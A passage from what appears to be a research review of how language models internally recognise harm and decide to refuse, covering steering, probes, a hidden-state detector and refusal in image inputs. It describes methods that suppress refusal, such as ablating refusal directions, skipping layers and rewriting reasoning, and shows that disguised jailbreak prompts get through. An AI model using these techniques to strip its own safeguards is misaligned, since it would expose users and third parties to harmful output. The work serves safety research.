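The refusal score, $\Delta_{\text{refuse}}$, has the same form but uses the last template token and the centres of refused and accepted requests.

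Here is an invented example. A model with three layers answers a request for help in secretly reading a partner's messages, and its hidden states have these cosines with the four centres:

| Layer | Harmful | Harmless | Difference | Refused | Accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.55 | −0.15 |
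| Average | | | **0.14** | | | **−0.12** |

The harm score is 0.14, which means that the model's state at the end of the user's message resembles the states that harmful requests produce. The refusal score is −0.12, which means that its state just before the reply resembles the states that come before an answer. If the model added a warning, a judge who saw only the reply would conclude that the model had recognised the harm and complied anyway. Without a warning, the judge might conclude that the model had missed the harm.

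In Llama 2, many harmful requests that the model answered had positive harm scores, and harmless requests that it refused had clearly negative ones. For requests that the model handled correctly, the harm and refusal scores tended to rise and fall together. This pattern would arise if recognising harm usually, but not always, led to refusal.

Models refused harmless requests when steered along either the harm direction, taken from the end of the request, or the refusal direction, taken from the end of the template. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of these requests when steered along the harm direction, at layer 9, and up to 100% when steered along the refusal direction, at layer 11. The harm direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2.

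The harmfulness and refusal directions had a low average cosine similarity, about 0.1 in Llama 2. For comparison, the states of new requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction when the model refused them and −0.14 when it accepted them. *HARC* (2026) also finds that the two directions diverge in Llama-3.1-8B, most in the late layers, and reports the same structure in five model families.

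The low cosine may partly result from the choice of token positions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that hidden states in four open models effectively use between about 8 and 15 dimensions at the template token where the model commits to its reply. At tokens within the prompt's content, they use more than 33 in the three models for which the paper reports a number. Content and decision directions therefore come from quite different sets of states, and Reblitz-Richardson argues that the architecture itself makes it more likely that they will be found nearly perpendicular.

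### A question that makes harm and refusal pull apart

Steering harmless requests cannot tell the two directions apart if both lead to refusals. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which recognising harm and using the language of refusal call for opposite replies. It has four steps:

1. They take a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room.
2. They rewrite it as something the user wants to do and add a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. The model should reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not.
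3. They check the reply without steering. For a harmless request, it should be "No".
4. They steer the hidden states along one of the two directions and see whether the reply changes.

In an ordinary chat, a model would naturally begin an answer with "Certainly" and a refusal with "No". The added question reverses how these words relate to harm, so the model should now say "Certainly" if it has come to treat the request as harmful, and "No" if it has only become more inclined to refuse.

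In Qwen2, steering along the harm direction changed many replies to harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, where the correct reply is "Certainly", subtracting the harm direction changed the reply to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3 with a reworded question.

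The strongest part of this evidence is that the harm direction both turns "No" into "Certainly" and causes refusals in ordinary prompts. Merely encouraging agreement could produce only the first effect, and merely encouraging refusal only the second. A shift in how the model assesses the request would explain both.

The result for the refusal direction seems less informative at first, because the model was already answering "No" to harmless requests and could hardly shift further that way. Subtracting the direction is a better test, and it tended to produce "Certainly", even though the harmless request had become no more dangerous. This is consistent with the direction controlling the opening words of a reply more than the model's assessment of harm.

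However, the comparison is weakened because the two interventions differ in place as well as direction. Zhao and colleagues added the harm direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token, including the template, because adding it to the request tokens alone had almost no effect. That lack of effect suggests that later processing depends on the refusal direction mainly at the end of the prompt. A vector added right before the reply can influence the first word without affecting how the model assesses the request. Adding the harm direction at the template tokens as well would show how much the place matters, and random vectors of the same length would provide a control.

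Reblitz-Richardson's work on OLMo-3-7B also provides indirect evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate signals. Removing the model's refusal direction lowered its refusal rate from 25% to zero, while a measure of its moral judgement went from 0.75 to 0.73. The evidence is indirect because judging that an act is wrong differs from recognising that a request is harmful, but the result shows that a model can stop refusing and still make closely related judgements.

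### A detector built on the harm score

If a model's hidden states register harm even when the model answers, developers could use them to detect harmful requests that it fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, which labels a request harmful if its harm score is above zero and harmless if the score is below zero. The centres used to compute the score come from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The detector needs no second model, since the hidden states are available before the reply begins.

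They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically to classify unsafe text. For each chat model, the test used requests that the model had got wrong: three kinds of disguised harmful request, plain harmful requests that it had answered, and harmless requests that it had refused. Each cell of the table gives Latent Guard's accuracy first and Llama Guard 3's second, both in per cent.

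| Requests the chat model got wrong | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a disruptive suffix | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Harmful, in persuasive wording | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Harmful, inside a misleading template | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmful, plainly worded | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmless but refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

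Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. Its lead on harmless requests matters as much as its lead on harmful ones, because a detector that flagged everything would score zero in the last row. The results for persuasive requests are harder to interpret. Latent Guard beat its rival in all of them but missed 58% of these requests in Llama 2, which fits a separate finding that persuasive wording sometimes lowered the harm score as well as the refusal score.

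Latent Guard did worse on text from other sources. On ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot, Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 92.6% of the safe messages and 47.2% of the unsafe ones. Latent Guard was worse on both, with 80.1% and 34.0% using Qwen2, and 83.5% and 31.7% using Llama 3. Using Llama 2, it correctly classified 72.7% of the unsafe messages but only 35.3% of the safe ones.

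On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, Latent Guard caught 20% to 53% of the harmful texts in each category with Qwen2 or Llama 3, and 80% to 94% with Llama 2. Llama Guard 3 caught 50% to 94%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 generalises better because it represents different kinds of harm more similarly. But the ToxicChat result suggests instead that the Llama 2 version flags many texts, whether or not they are harmful.

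Adding a few examples from each category to the harmful centre raised the share of harmful texts flagged by the Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions to between 83% and 96%. The results don't show how many harmless texts the enlarged detector would flag. Many of the harmful texts were hostile statements rather than instructions, and the original centres contained few examples like them. The harm score therefore measures resemblance to a particular sample of harmful requests, so it works well on some new requests and poorly on others.

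Harm seems to have several directions even within requests. Zhao and colleagues computed a separate harm direction for each of several risk categories in Qwen2. The harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the average for the corresponding refusal direction was 0.89. They then added the question about harm to requests from this category. Subtracting the category's own harm direction made the model reply "No" every time, compared with 32% of the time for the political campaigning direction and 52% for an average over all categories. Harm recognition in this model therefore looks like several related signals that lead to a more uniform refusal signal.

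### Recognition without the means to refuse

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested in *Knowing without Acting* whether a strong enough harm signal could cause refusal by itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, they estimated one direction for recognising harm and another for carrying out a refusal. They then disabled the components responsible for refusal and strengthened the recognition direction by a wide range of amounts. The replies became more explicitly harmful, but the refusal rate stayed at 0%.

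So with the refusal components disabled, the experiment detected no other route by which strengthening recognition could lead to refusal. This doesn't show whether recognition normally causes refusal, because disabling those components would stop refusals, however strong recognition was, whether recognition normally activates them or is unrelated to them. Wu and colleagues also estimated the recognition direction with the refusal components disabled, to keep refusal out of it, so some of the separation is built into the definition.

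In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues left the refusal components working. They wrote 100 prompts with both an innocent and a sinister reading, such as a request for an effective way to silence someone who is talking loudly. They then steered the models along the recognition direction and sorted the replies. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Reply to 100 ambiguous prompts | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
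|---|---|---|---|
| Sinister reading, without steering | 4 | 27 | 8 |
| Sinister reading, with steering | 42 | 74 | 96 |
| Refusals among the steered replies | 4 | 69 | 90 |

In Mistral and Qwen2.5, strengthening recognition almost always led to refusal when the model adopted the sinister reading, which suggests a close connection from recognition to refusal in those models. Llama 3.1 refused in only 4 such cases and wrote dark or threatening text with warnings in 38, which is good evidence that recognition and refusal are not a single signal in that model.

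The second conclusion is less certain because the scoring counted a refusal as a sinister reading. The table would look the same if the vector had made Qwen2.5 refuse without changing how it interpreted the prompt. The question about harm that Zhao and colleagues added to requests would help distinguish these cases, since a model that had only become more inclined to refuse would not start answering it with "Certainly".

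Wu and colleagues also steered the models along the refusal direction on harmless requests. Llama 3.1, which had refused none of these requests, then refused 96% of one set and 64% of another. Mistral refused 42% and 6%, and Qwen2.5 refused 18% and 28%. The models that refused most readily after a change in recognition responded least to the refusal direction. Either their refusal signal is harder to capture with one direction, as Wu and colleagues suggest for Qwen2.5, or the method estimated that direction less well.

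### How far the separation can be trusted

Zhao and colleagues call the harm score a model's "belief" about a request, but the score is a difference between distances, and hidden states can be close because requests share a topic, phrasing or length. The score does not just respond to alarming words, since the XSTest questions contain such words and still score as harmless. However, the boundary at zero is a convention, and the researchers acknowledge that the right threshold may lie elsewhere. When a model answers a request that scores just above zero, the score is therefore weak evidence that the model recognised the request as harmful.

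The two positions also differ in whether the token itself varies between prompts. The last template token is the same for every prompt a model receives, so any difference in its hidden state must come from the context. The last token of the request may be a word, a full stop or a question mark, and its hidden state partly reflects which. If the harmful examples end in a full stop less often than the harmless ones, a harm direction will include some information about punctuation. The test with the added question partly guards against this, because a direction for punctuation should not change a model's answer about harm. Templates differ between models, so the last template token differs too, and a finding about one template may not carry over to another.

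Most of these models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues studied models with up to 72 billion, but they tested whether refusal can be controlled, not whether it is separate from recognising harm. Zhao and colleagues say their findings may not hold in larger models, and regard them as proof that the two signals can be separated rather than as a full account of either.

Results may also depend on which copy of a model is studied. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to 1-billion-parameter models from 75 pretraining runs. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 disguised harmful prompts. Across prompts, the correlation between two models' failure rates was 0.984 when they came from the same pretraining run and 0.811 when they came from separate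 runs on the same data. The study measured replies, not hidden states, but it gives reason for caution about studies that examine one released copy of each model. The requests that a model recognises as harmful but still answers may differ in a second copy trained the same way.

Zhang and colleagues found that Llama refused harmful and harmless requests alike when they were written in lookalike characters. They wanted to know whether the characters had damaged the model's ability to recognise harm or only its use of that recognition in deciding whether to refuse. Damaged recognition calls for more or better safety data, whereas intact recognition calls for repairing its connection to refusal. The researchers tried to settle the question with a probe trained elsewhere and transferred to the new format, but they withdrew the attempt and listed it as a defect of their method.

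All of these experiments used typed text, and a picture of a written request is a greater change of format. Wu and colleagues state this limit and leave multimodal models to future work. When the request is in a picture, the last token of the user's message may belong to a neutral typed sentence after the picture. That token can draw on the words in the picture, but researchers have to measure vision-language models directly to find out whether its hidden state groups requests by harm, as the hidden state at the end of a typed request does.

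## How recognised harm is turned into a refusal

If recognising harm and refusing are separate signals, something inside the model has to connect them. Researchers picture a chain in which some components detect the harm, others pass the result on, and late layers raise the probability of the words that begin a refusal. A model can therefore recognise harm and still answer if a later link fails.

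### Requests that a model recognised as harmful but answered

In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) found many such failures in a model that saves computation by skipping layers. A small network called a router decides whether to run or skip each layer for each token. Their main example was FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that can skip any of the last 16 of its 32 layers. It gave harmful answers to 41.7% of the requests in WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful prompts, compared with 8.3% for the ordinary model.

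To find out whether the skipping had damaged recognition, they trained a linear probe at each layer on the hidden state of the last input token. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, the layer 16 probe would rank the harmful one higher about 95% of the time (0.946). For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the layer 20 probe classified the prompt as harmful, but the model still gave a harmful answer.

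Li and Harris then changed only one routing decision, at a later layer. In one example, the model refused to write a fake news report about a government disaster when layer 21 ran but wrote it when that layer was skipped. The probe at layer 16 had strongly marked the prompt as harmful, and skipping a later layer could not change its score.

Such reversals were rare. Among cases where two automatic judges agreed, skipping one layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer for six prompt-layer pairs, and running a skipped layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals stayed refusals. A single later step can therefore decide the outcome after the harm has become readable, but it usually doesn't.

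The effect of restoring the skipped layers also depended on when they ran. When Li and Harris restored them only while the model processed the prompt, harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 41.7% to 9.6%. Restoring them only while it wrote the answer lowered the rate to 36.4%. Most of the loss in safety therefore came from skipping the layers during prompt processing. However, restoring them only at that stage also raised refusals of the harmless XSTest questions from 12.0% to 27.6%, while restoring them at both stages lowered refusals to 7.2%.

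In another case, the researchers took a harmless request for a tutorial on finding and repairing login vulnerabilities and replaced its last input token's state at layer 16 with the state from a harmful request on the same topic. The response began with a statement that the model was not capable of providing tutorials, then outlined how developers could repair the vulnerabilities. The swap had transferred some tendency to refuse without replacing the task. A random vector of the same length did not produce this opening.

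The figure of 62 in 200 is not an estimate for ordinary models, which run every layer. It also depends on where the researchers set the boundary, as does the harm score of Zhao and colleagues.

### Heads that pass the signal on

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) searches for the components that connect detection to refusal. An earlier study by Frank found that detection alone is a poor guide to behaviour. In four models, linear probes identified politically sensitive Chinese topics with 94% to 99% accuracy, yet Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of its replies, while GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers in 88%.

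The new study focuses on Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. Frank paired each sensitive prompt with a harmless twin. For each model, he measured the negative log-likelihood of the twin's ordinary answer after each prompt, which is higher when the answer is less probable. He then swapped the activity of one attention head between the two runs.

Suppose that the ordinary answer scores 1.00 after the harmless twin and 3.00 after the sensitive prompt, a gap of 2.00. There are two swaps to try:

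1. Run the sensitive prompt with the head's activity from the harmless run. If the score falls from 3.00 to 2.90, the head's necessity is 0.10 / 2.00 = 5%.
2. Run the harmless prompt with the head's activity from the sensitive run. If the score rises from 1.00 to 1.06, the head's sufficiency is 0.06 / 2.00 = 3%.

Frank calls a head with both necessity and sufficiency a gate, which can start the shift away from an ordinary answer. He calls a head with necessity but little sufficiency an amplifier, which strengthens the shift without starting it. Finally, he silenced each gate and checked whether later heads contributed less to the refusal words.

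| Model | Layer of the gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads that contributed less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

In Qwen3-8B, the signal that marks a prompt as sensitive forms at layers 15 and 16, just before the gate. The gate attends mainly to the sensitive word, or to punctuation when the prompt is harmless. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position tokens, as expected if they strengthen an existing signal. The gate adds less than 1% to the model's final preference for refusal words, and 291 of the 1,152 heads have a larger direct effect. A search for heads that directly promote refusal would therefore miss the gate.

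The gates' effects are small, though. In Qwen3-8B, the best candidate accounts for about 1% of the gap, but Frank ran the swaps on only ten of the model's heads, so the others could include a stronger gate. Feed-forward blocks supply about 23% of the direct effect, and he has not broken down their contribution. The Qwen prompts concerned Chinese politics, and the model refused only 9 of 120 outright, so its gate is part of a signal that favours refusal but rarely produces one.

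Tests on actual replies confirm that the gate does not control refusal by itself. In a human-labelled sample, Phi-4-mini refused all 33 harmful requests, and 32 with its gate silenced. Intervening on ten heads across several layers reduced the refusals to 8, so in Phi, at least, refusal depends on many heads working together. In Gemma-2-2B, refusals fell only from 30 to 29 out of 30, even when Frank intervened on all the groups of heads he had selected.

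Reblitz-Richardson found a similarly wide spread in OLMo-3-7B. One head supplied 11.7% of the attention heads' refusal-specific contribution at the end of the prompt, the top ten supplied 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. Feed-forward blocks supplied 38% of the total written at that position.

### How much of the model's judgement reaches the decision

A model's refusals might draw on everything it has learned about right and wrong, or only on a simpler representation of danger. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3, whose developer publishes copies saved during training. He used texts with and without moral content to find the directions that carry moral information, which he collectively calls the moral subspace.

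These moral directions barely changed after pretraining, with a cosine of 0.999 between their pretrained and final versions. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model. Later training seems to create most of the refusal direction, so it is less obvious that refusal would use the moral information learned in pretraining.

The main experiment used 42 pairs of closely matched requests that call for opposite moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson exchanged internal activity between the two requests at the token just before the reply. He then recorded the change along two directions, one for refusing and one for disapproving. Next he limited the exchange to $k$ directions of the moral subspace and computed

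$$R(k) = \frac{\text{change when only } k \text{ directions are exchanged}}{\text{change when everything is exchanged}}.$$

If a full exchange moved the refusal reading by 0.50 and a limited one moved it by 0.12, for example, $R$ would be 0.24. The table gives the measured values, and the last column gives the predictions of a formula that he fitted to them:

$$R_{\text{refusal}}(k) \approx \min\bigl(0.25,\; R_{\text{judgement}}(k)\bigr).$$

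| Directions exchanged | Judgement | Refusal | Formula for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

According to the formula, refusal responds to moral information in the same way as judgement until it reaches a ceiling of about a quarter. Beyond that point, more moral information changes only the judgement. Exchanging a single direction for harm gave 0.33 for refusal, within the 0.10 margin Reblitz-Richardson had set in advance. He therefore interprets the ceiling as the contribution of harm, and concludes that OLMo-3 refuses because of perceived harm and makes little use of its wider moral knowledge.

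The levelling-off is better supported than the formula. Three of the four points lie on the flat part, where the formula predicts a constant. Only the first point tests the other part, and there both readings are close to zero. A constant refusal value near 0.25 from three directions onwards would fit about as well. The evidence that refusal and judgement differ is also weaker than the table suggests, since the reported interval for the difference, −0.07 to 0.39, includes zero.

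About 76% of what changes refusal between paired requests also lies outside all 16 directions of the moral subspace. Some of it may well be information about harm, because the harm direction lies mostly outside that subspace too. In one test, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe requests, so most of these readings describe a leaning towards refusal rather than an actual refusal.

The other three models differ from OLMo-3 and from each other:

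- In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal responded to moral content as broadly as judgement did, with values of 0.85 and 0.79. The harm direction alone gave 0.59.
- In Qwen2.5-7B, refusal reached 0.54 and the harm direction alone gave 0.38. With 19 pairs, the experiment could not settle whether refusal uses less moral information than judgement.
- In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, the refusal direction was closer to harm than to other moral content, with cosines of 0.49 and 0.13. This is only a correlation, since Reblitz-Richardson did not run the exchange on this model.

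The Llama results also weaken the earlier evidence from OLMo-3 that a model can stop refusing and keep its moral judgement. Removing Llama's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions left it at about 0.75.

Refusal also seems to become fixed at different depths in the two models. In Llama, removing the harmful content lowered the refusal reading in earlier layers but not at layer 16. In OLMo-3, removing it still lowered the reading at the layer where the harm signal feeds into refusal.

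### Detection in the middle layers, writing in the late ones

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) traced the path from recognised harm to refusal further towards the output. Multilingual models often refuse harmful requests in English but answer the same requests in less common languages, and the researchers wanted to know which step fails. They studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and major Indian languages. It is a mixture of experts, meaning most layers contain many small networks and each token passes through only a few of them.

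Kompella and Mahajan computed a harm direction for each of six languages. At layer 11, the average cosine similarity was 0.90 between the English direction and the Indian-language directions, and 0.95 among the Indian-language directions. The model therefore represents harm in nearly the same way in each language. Weaker detection could still contribute to the gap, because the English signal was roughly one and a half times as strong and probes found harm about seven percentage points more accurately in English. Their conclusion that the gap is not a failure of detection goes a little too far.

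Along the harm direction, refused and answered requests differed most at layer 9. The total difference between their hidden states kept growing, from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. This total difference was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction throughout, with a cosine that never exceeded 0.10 in absolute value.

Technical factors partly explain both results. The hidden states in layer 18 are unusually large, which would enlarge almost any difference measured there. Kompella and Mahajan took the harm direction from the request and the refusal direction from the point where the model gives its verdict, and different positions tend to produce different directions, as in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues described earlier.

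Steering gives better evidence of how recognised harm and refusal are connected. Adding the harm direction once, at layer 10, raised the estimated log-probability of a refusal word by 1.7 at that layer, a factor of about 5.5. The effect faded within a few layers and had disappeared by the output. Adding the direction again for every token the model wrote made it refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones. A random vector of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. In this model, recognised harm seems to affect refusal gradually, as the model writes.

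Steering was also less effective at later layers. In a separate test, repeated steering produced refusals in 80% to 93% of cases at layers 5 to 10, but in 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. The model had probably mostly decided whether to refuse by then.

Kompella and Mahajan also estimated how much each part of the network pushes towards a refusal. The experts in the last layer pushed strongly towards it, and the attention in the same layer pushed almost as strongly against it. Halving this attention's output made Sarvam refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered. It changed the outcome for only 1 of 35 harmless requests and raised perplexity by 9%. Amplifying the experts, by contrast, degraded the model's writing. Whether Sarvam refuses can therefore depend on the parts of the network that suppress refusal as well as those that promote it.

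They found a similar late pair in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture of experts, where the opposing attention comes a few layers before the experts. That version does not write out its reasoning, so the check doesn't show whether harm also affects refusal gradually in that model.

Late layers can also shape the wording of a refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) removes the part of Gemma-2-9B's refusal direction associated with harmful requests, and reports almost no effect at layer 9 but a strong one at layer 20. At layer 31, the effect persisted, and many replies changed from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings that the request was dangerous. A search for stock refusal phrases could miss these warnings.

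### A narrow band for refusal

The studies described so far follow a signal through the layers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead studied how few consecutive layers a behaviour depends on, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. For each behaviour, they measured the effect of disabling a chosen set of weights throughout the model. They then looked for the shortest run of layers in which disabling only the chosen weights within those layers had nearly the full effect.

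For refusal, changing five to seven layers, or 11% to 16% of each model, was enough. These layers lay between the middle third and the upper half of the network. For the ability to write harmful content, changing only the lower or upper half of any model was not enough. In Llama, changing one block of consecutive layers that made up half the model came close to the full effect. No block of a quarter of the layers did, and harmfulness scores stayed at 0.61 or above, compared with 0.67 in the untouched model. In the two Qwen models, no block of half the layers was enough.

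This difference may help explain why refusals are fragile. Disturbing a small part of the network can stop a model from refusing while leaving most of its ability to produce harmful content. But the comparison is imperfect because the researchers selected the refusal weights with an older method, which selects about 2,600 times as many refusal weights as the much sparser method they developed and used for harmful generation. When a method selects that many weights, a few layers can contain more of the important ones.

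The band also seems to conflict with Frank's results in Phi-4-mini, where silencing a group of heads within one layer left 30 of 33 refusals in place. The two findings are compatible if refusal depends on several adjacent layers and on their feed-forward blocks as well as their heads.

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether models without these weights could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Without the weights for harmful generation, Llama still labelled every harmful request as harmful, but the share of harmless requests it mislabelled rose from 2% to 32%. Disabling the refusal weights in Qwen2.5-14B reduced the share of harmful requests it identified from 99% to either 63% or 18%, depending on how the researchers had chosen the weights. Recognition and refusal therefore share some mechanisms or depend on each other in that model. These figures come from the models' written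 answers, not their hidden states.

### When the model reasons in writing

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and every later token can draw on that text. Recognised harm can therefore lead to refusal through the written reasoning as well as through hidden states. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated these two routes in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had refused all 100 harmful requests in their test. They weakened the internal refusal signal and varied the reasoning the model could use.

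| Internal refusal signal | Reasoning before the answer | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0% |
| Weakened | Original | 39% |
| Weakened | None | 70% |
| Weakened | Written afresh | 94% |
| Unchanged | Taken from the weakened model | 48% |

In the last row, only the text of the reasoning changed, yet the model answered almost half of the requests it had originally refused. In the second row, the reasoning stayed the same but the internal signal was weaker, and the model still refused most of them. Each route can therefore partly make up for the other.

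The 70% is harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues did not report how often the model answers when its reasoning is removed and its refusal signal is left unchanged. Removing the reasoning alone might make the model answer more often, since it learned to answer after reasoning. They also noticed that the original reasoning tended to stress ethics, but did not test whether those passages caused the refusals.

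Reasoning can change GPT-OSS-20B's decision in either direction. When Reblitz-Richardson began the model's reasoning with an analysis that presented harmless requests as suspicious, the model refused all seven he tried. When the analysis instead presented harmful requests as innocent, the model answered 6 of 10 that it had otherwise refused, and 5 of 10 when he repeated the test. The samples are tiny, but the model had not fixed its decision before it started to reason.

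*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that, in six models of the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, probes could detect harm at every point sampled in the reasoning, though less well in the middle. The feed-forward layers contributed little towards a refusal a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but strongly where the answer began.

The written reasoning could explain both the late contribution in the Qwen models and the gradual effect in Sarvam-30B, though the two may seem to conflict. A model might write its view of the request into its reasoning with little internal push towards refusing, then use that text to produce a refusal at the start of the answer. The results of Yang and colleagues' exchange of reasoning texts are consistent with this. To test it, researchers would have to change the Qwen models' reasoning and check whether the late contribution also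 changed.

### Where the accounts agree and where they differ

The studies agree most clearly on the order in which harm recognition and refusal occur. The three that measured both found that a model's sensitivity to the request can be detected from around the middle of the network, and that components that affect refusal lie at or beyond that point.

| Study | Model and number of layers | Where detection is readable | Where refusal can still change or takes shape |
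|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | Qwen3-8B, 36 | Layers 15–16 | Gate at 17, main amplifiers at 22–23 |
| Li and Harris | Llama 3 8B with skipping, 32 | Strong by layer 16 | Single changes at 20 and 21 reversed some outcomes |
| Kompella and Mahajan | Sarvam-30B, 19 | Clearest at layers 9–11 | Largest contributions at 18 |

The depths are only roughly comparable because a probe does not show where the model uses the information. Frank's figures for Qwen3-8B also concern political sensitivity, which the model may not process in the same way as harm.

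The studies differ more on how concentrated the mechanism is. Orgad and colleagues reproduced a whole-model effect within a few layers, whereas Reblitz-Richardson needed 67 heads to account for most of the attention's contribution in OLMo-3. These results describe different properties. Many heads can contribute to a refusal even if they all depend on a short stretch of the network. Neither study tested both properties in the same model.

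The signal that links recognising harm to refusing also varies between models. OLMo-3 seems to refuse based on a fairly narrow signal of harm, and Llama-3.1 based on broader moral content. In reasoning models, some of the signal is passed on as text. A fix that works in one model, such as strengthening its response to harm, may therefore work less well in another.

These studies also used only typed text, and some of the parts they identify may work differently with images. Frank's gate attends to the token of the sensitive word, but a word in a picture has no single token. The gate could respond only after the model had assembled the word, perhaps at a later layer or token. If that happened after the gate's layer, the model could read the request correctly and still fail to start a refusal. The results for Sarvam's languages suggest a different failure, in which the harm signal is present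 but weaker and the late layers make less use of it. Researchers can distinguish the two failures by measuring the harm and refusal signals at each layer for the same request, both typed and as an image.

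## Why words in an image trigger refusal more often than pictures do

A harmful request can reach a vision-language model as typed words, as text rendered in an image, or as a picture of the activity. Li and colleagues compared all three in ten models. When the typed message asked only for the steps of the activity in the image, every model refused rendered requests more often than harmful pictures. They propose that the model reads the words in the image, which then activate a refusal pathway learned from typed text. They searched for this pathway inside the models, but their findings support only part of the explanation.

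### Isolating the effect of the image

An image usually comes with a typed message, and in many older safety tests the message alone reveals the harm. In the datasets that *VLSBench* (2024) examined, the text was harmful on its own in nearly every harmful pair of image and text. The exceptions made up less than 1% of the samples, so a model could pass these tests without using the image.

Li and colleagues designed a test set called VISAFE-EVAL to avoid this problem. It combines each of 472 harmful requests with three typed messages and eight image conditions, which gives about 11,300 tests per model. The typed messages are:

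- a harmful message, which is the request itself
- a neutral message, which says that the image shows an activity and asks for detailed steps to perform it
- a harmless message, which is an unrelated question from a pool that models almost always answer.

In five of the conditions, the request comes with no image, a blank white square, random noise, an ordinary photograph or a harmful picture. In the other three, the image shows the words of the request in print, in a handwritten style or as a poster.

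The neutral message best isolates the image's effect. Its wording never changes, so if a model refuses one image and answers another, the images must have caused the difference. The model also has to work out what the image shows before it can list any steps. The harmful message can cause a refusal by itself, and the model can answer the harmless one without using the image.

Two features of the design make refusals more likely for rendered text, though. Li and colleagues kept only requests that most of the models refused in typed form, so they selected for wording that triggers refusal but not for pictures that do. The neutral message also wrongly implies that a page of text shows a scene. A model might reply that it could see text but no activity, and the judge would probably count this non-answer as a refusal.

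### Rendered requests compared with harmful pictures

The table gives refusal rates in per cent. The typed requests had no image. The next two columns pair the neutral message with either the printed request or a harmful picture.

| Model | Typed request | Rendered request | Harmful picture | Rendered minus picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 61.7 | 10.4 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 93.9 | 50.8 | 43.1 |
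| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 87.1 | 55.4 | 31.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 89.2 | 57.8 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 72.3 | 56.3 | 16.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.6 | 88.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 95.1 | 89.2 | 5.9 |

The gap averages 22 percentage points but varies widely. Four models refused about nine in ten harmful pictures, so a picture can often trigger refusal without any harmful words. Li and colleagues do not report how often models refused harmless pictures or harmless writing with the neutral message, so some of these refusals may have nothing to do with harm. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) includes the control for harmless writing. It always uses a typed request to describe the image, and renders both harmful and harmless instructions as text in the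 image.

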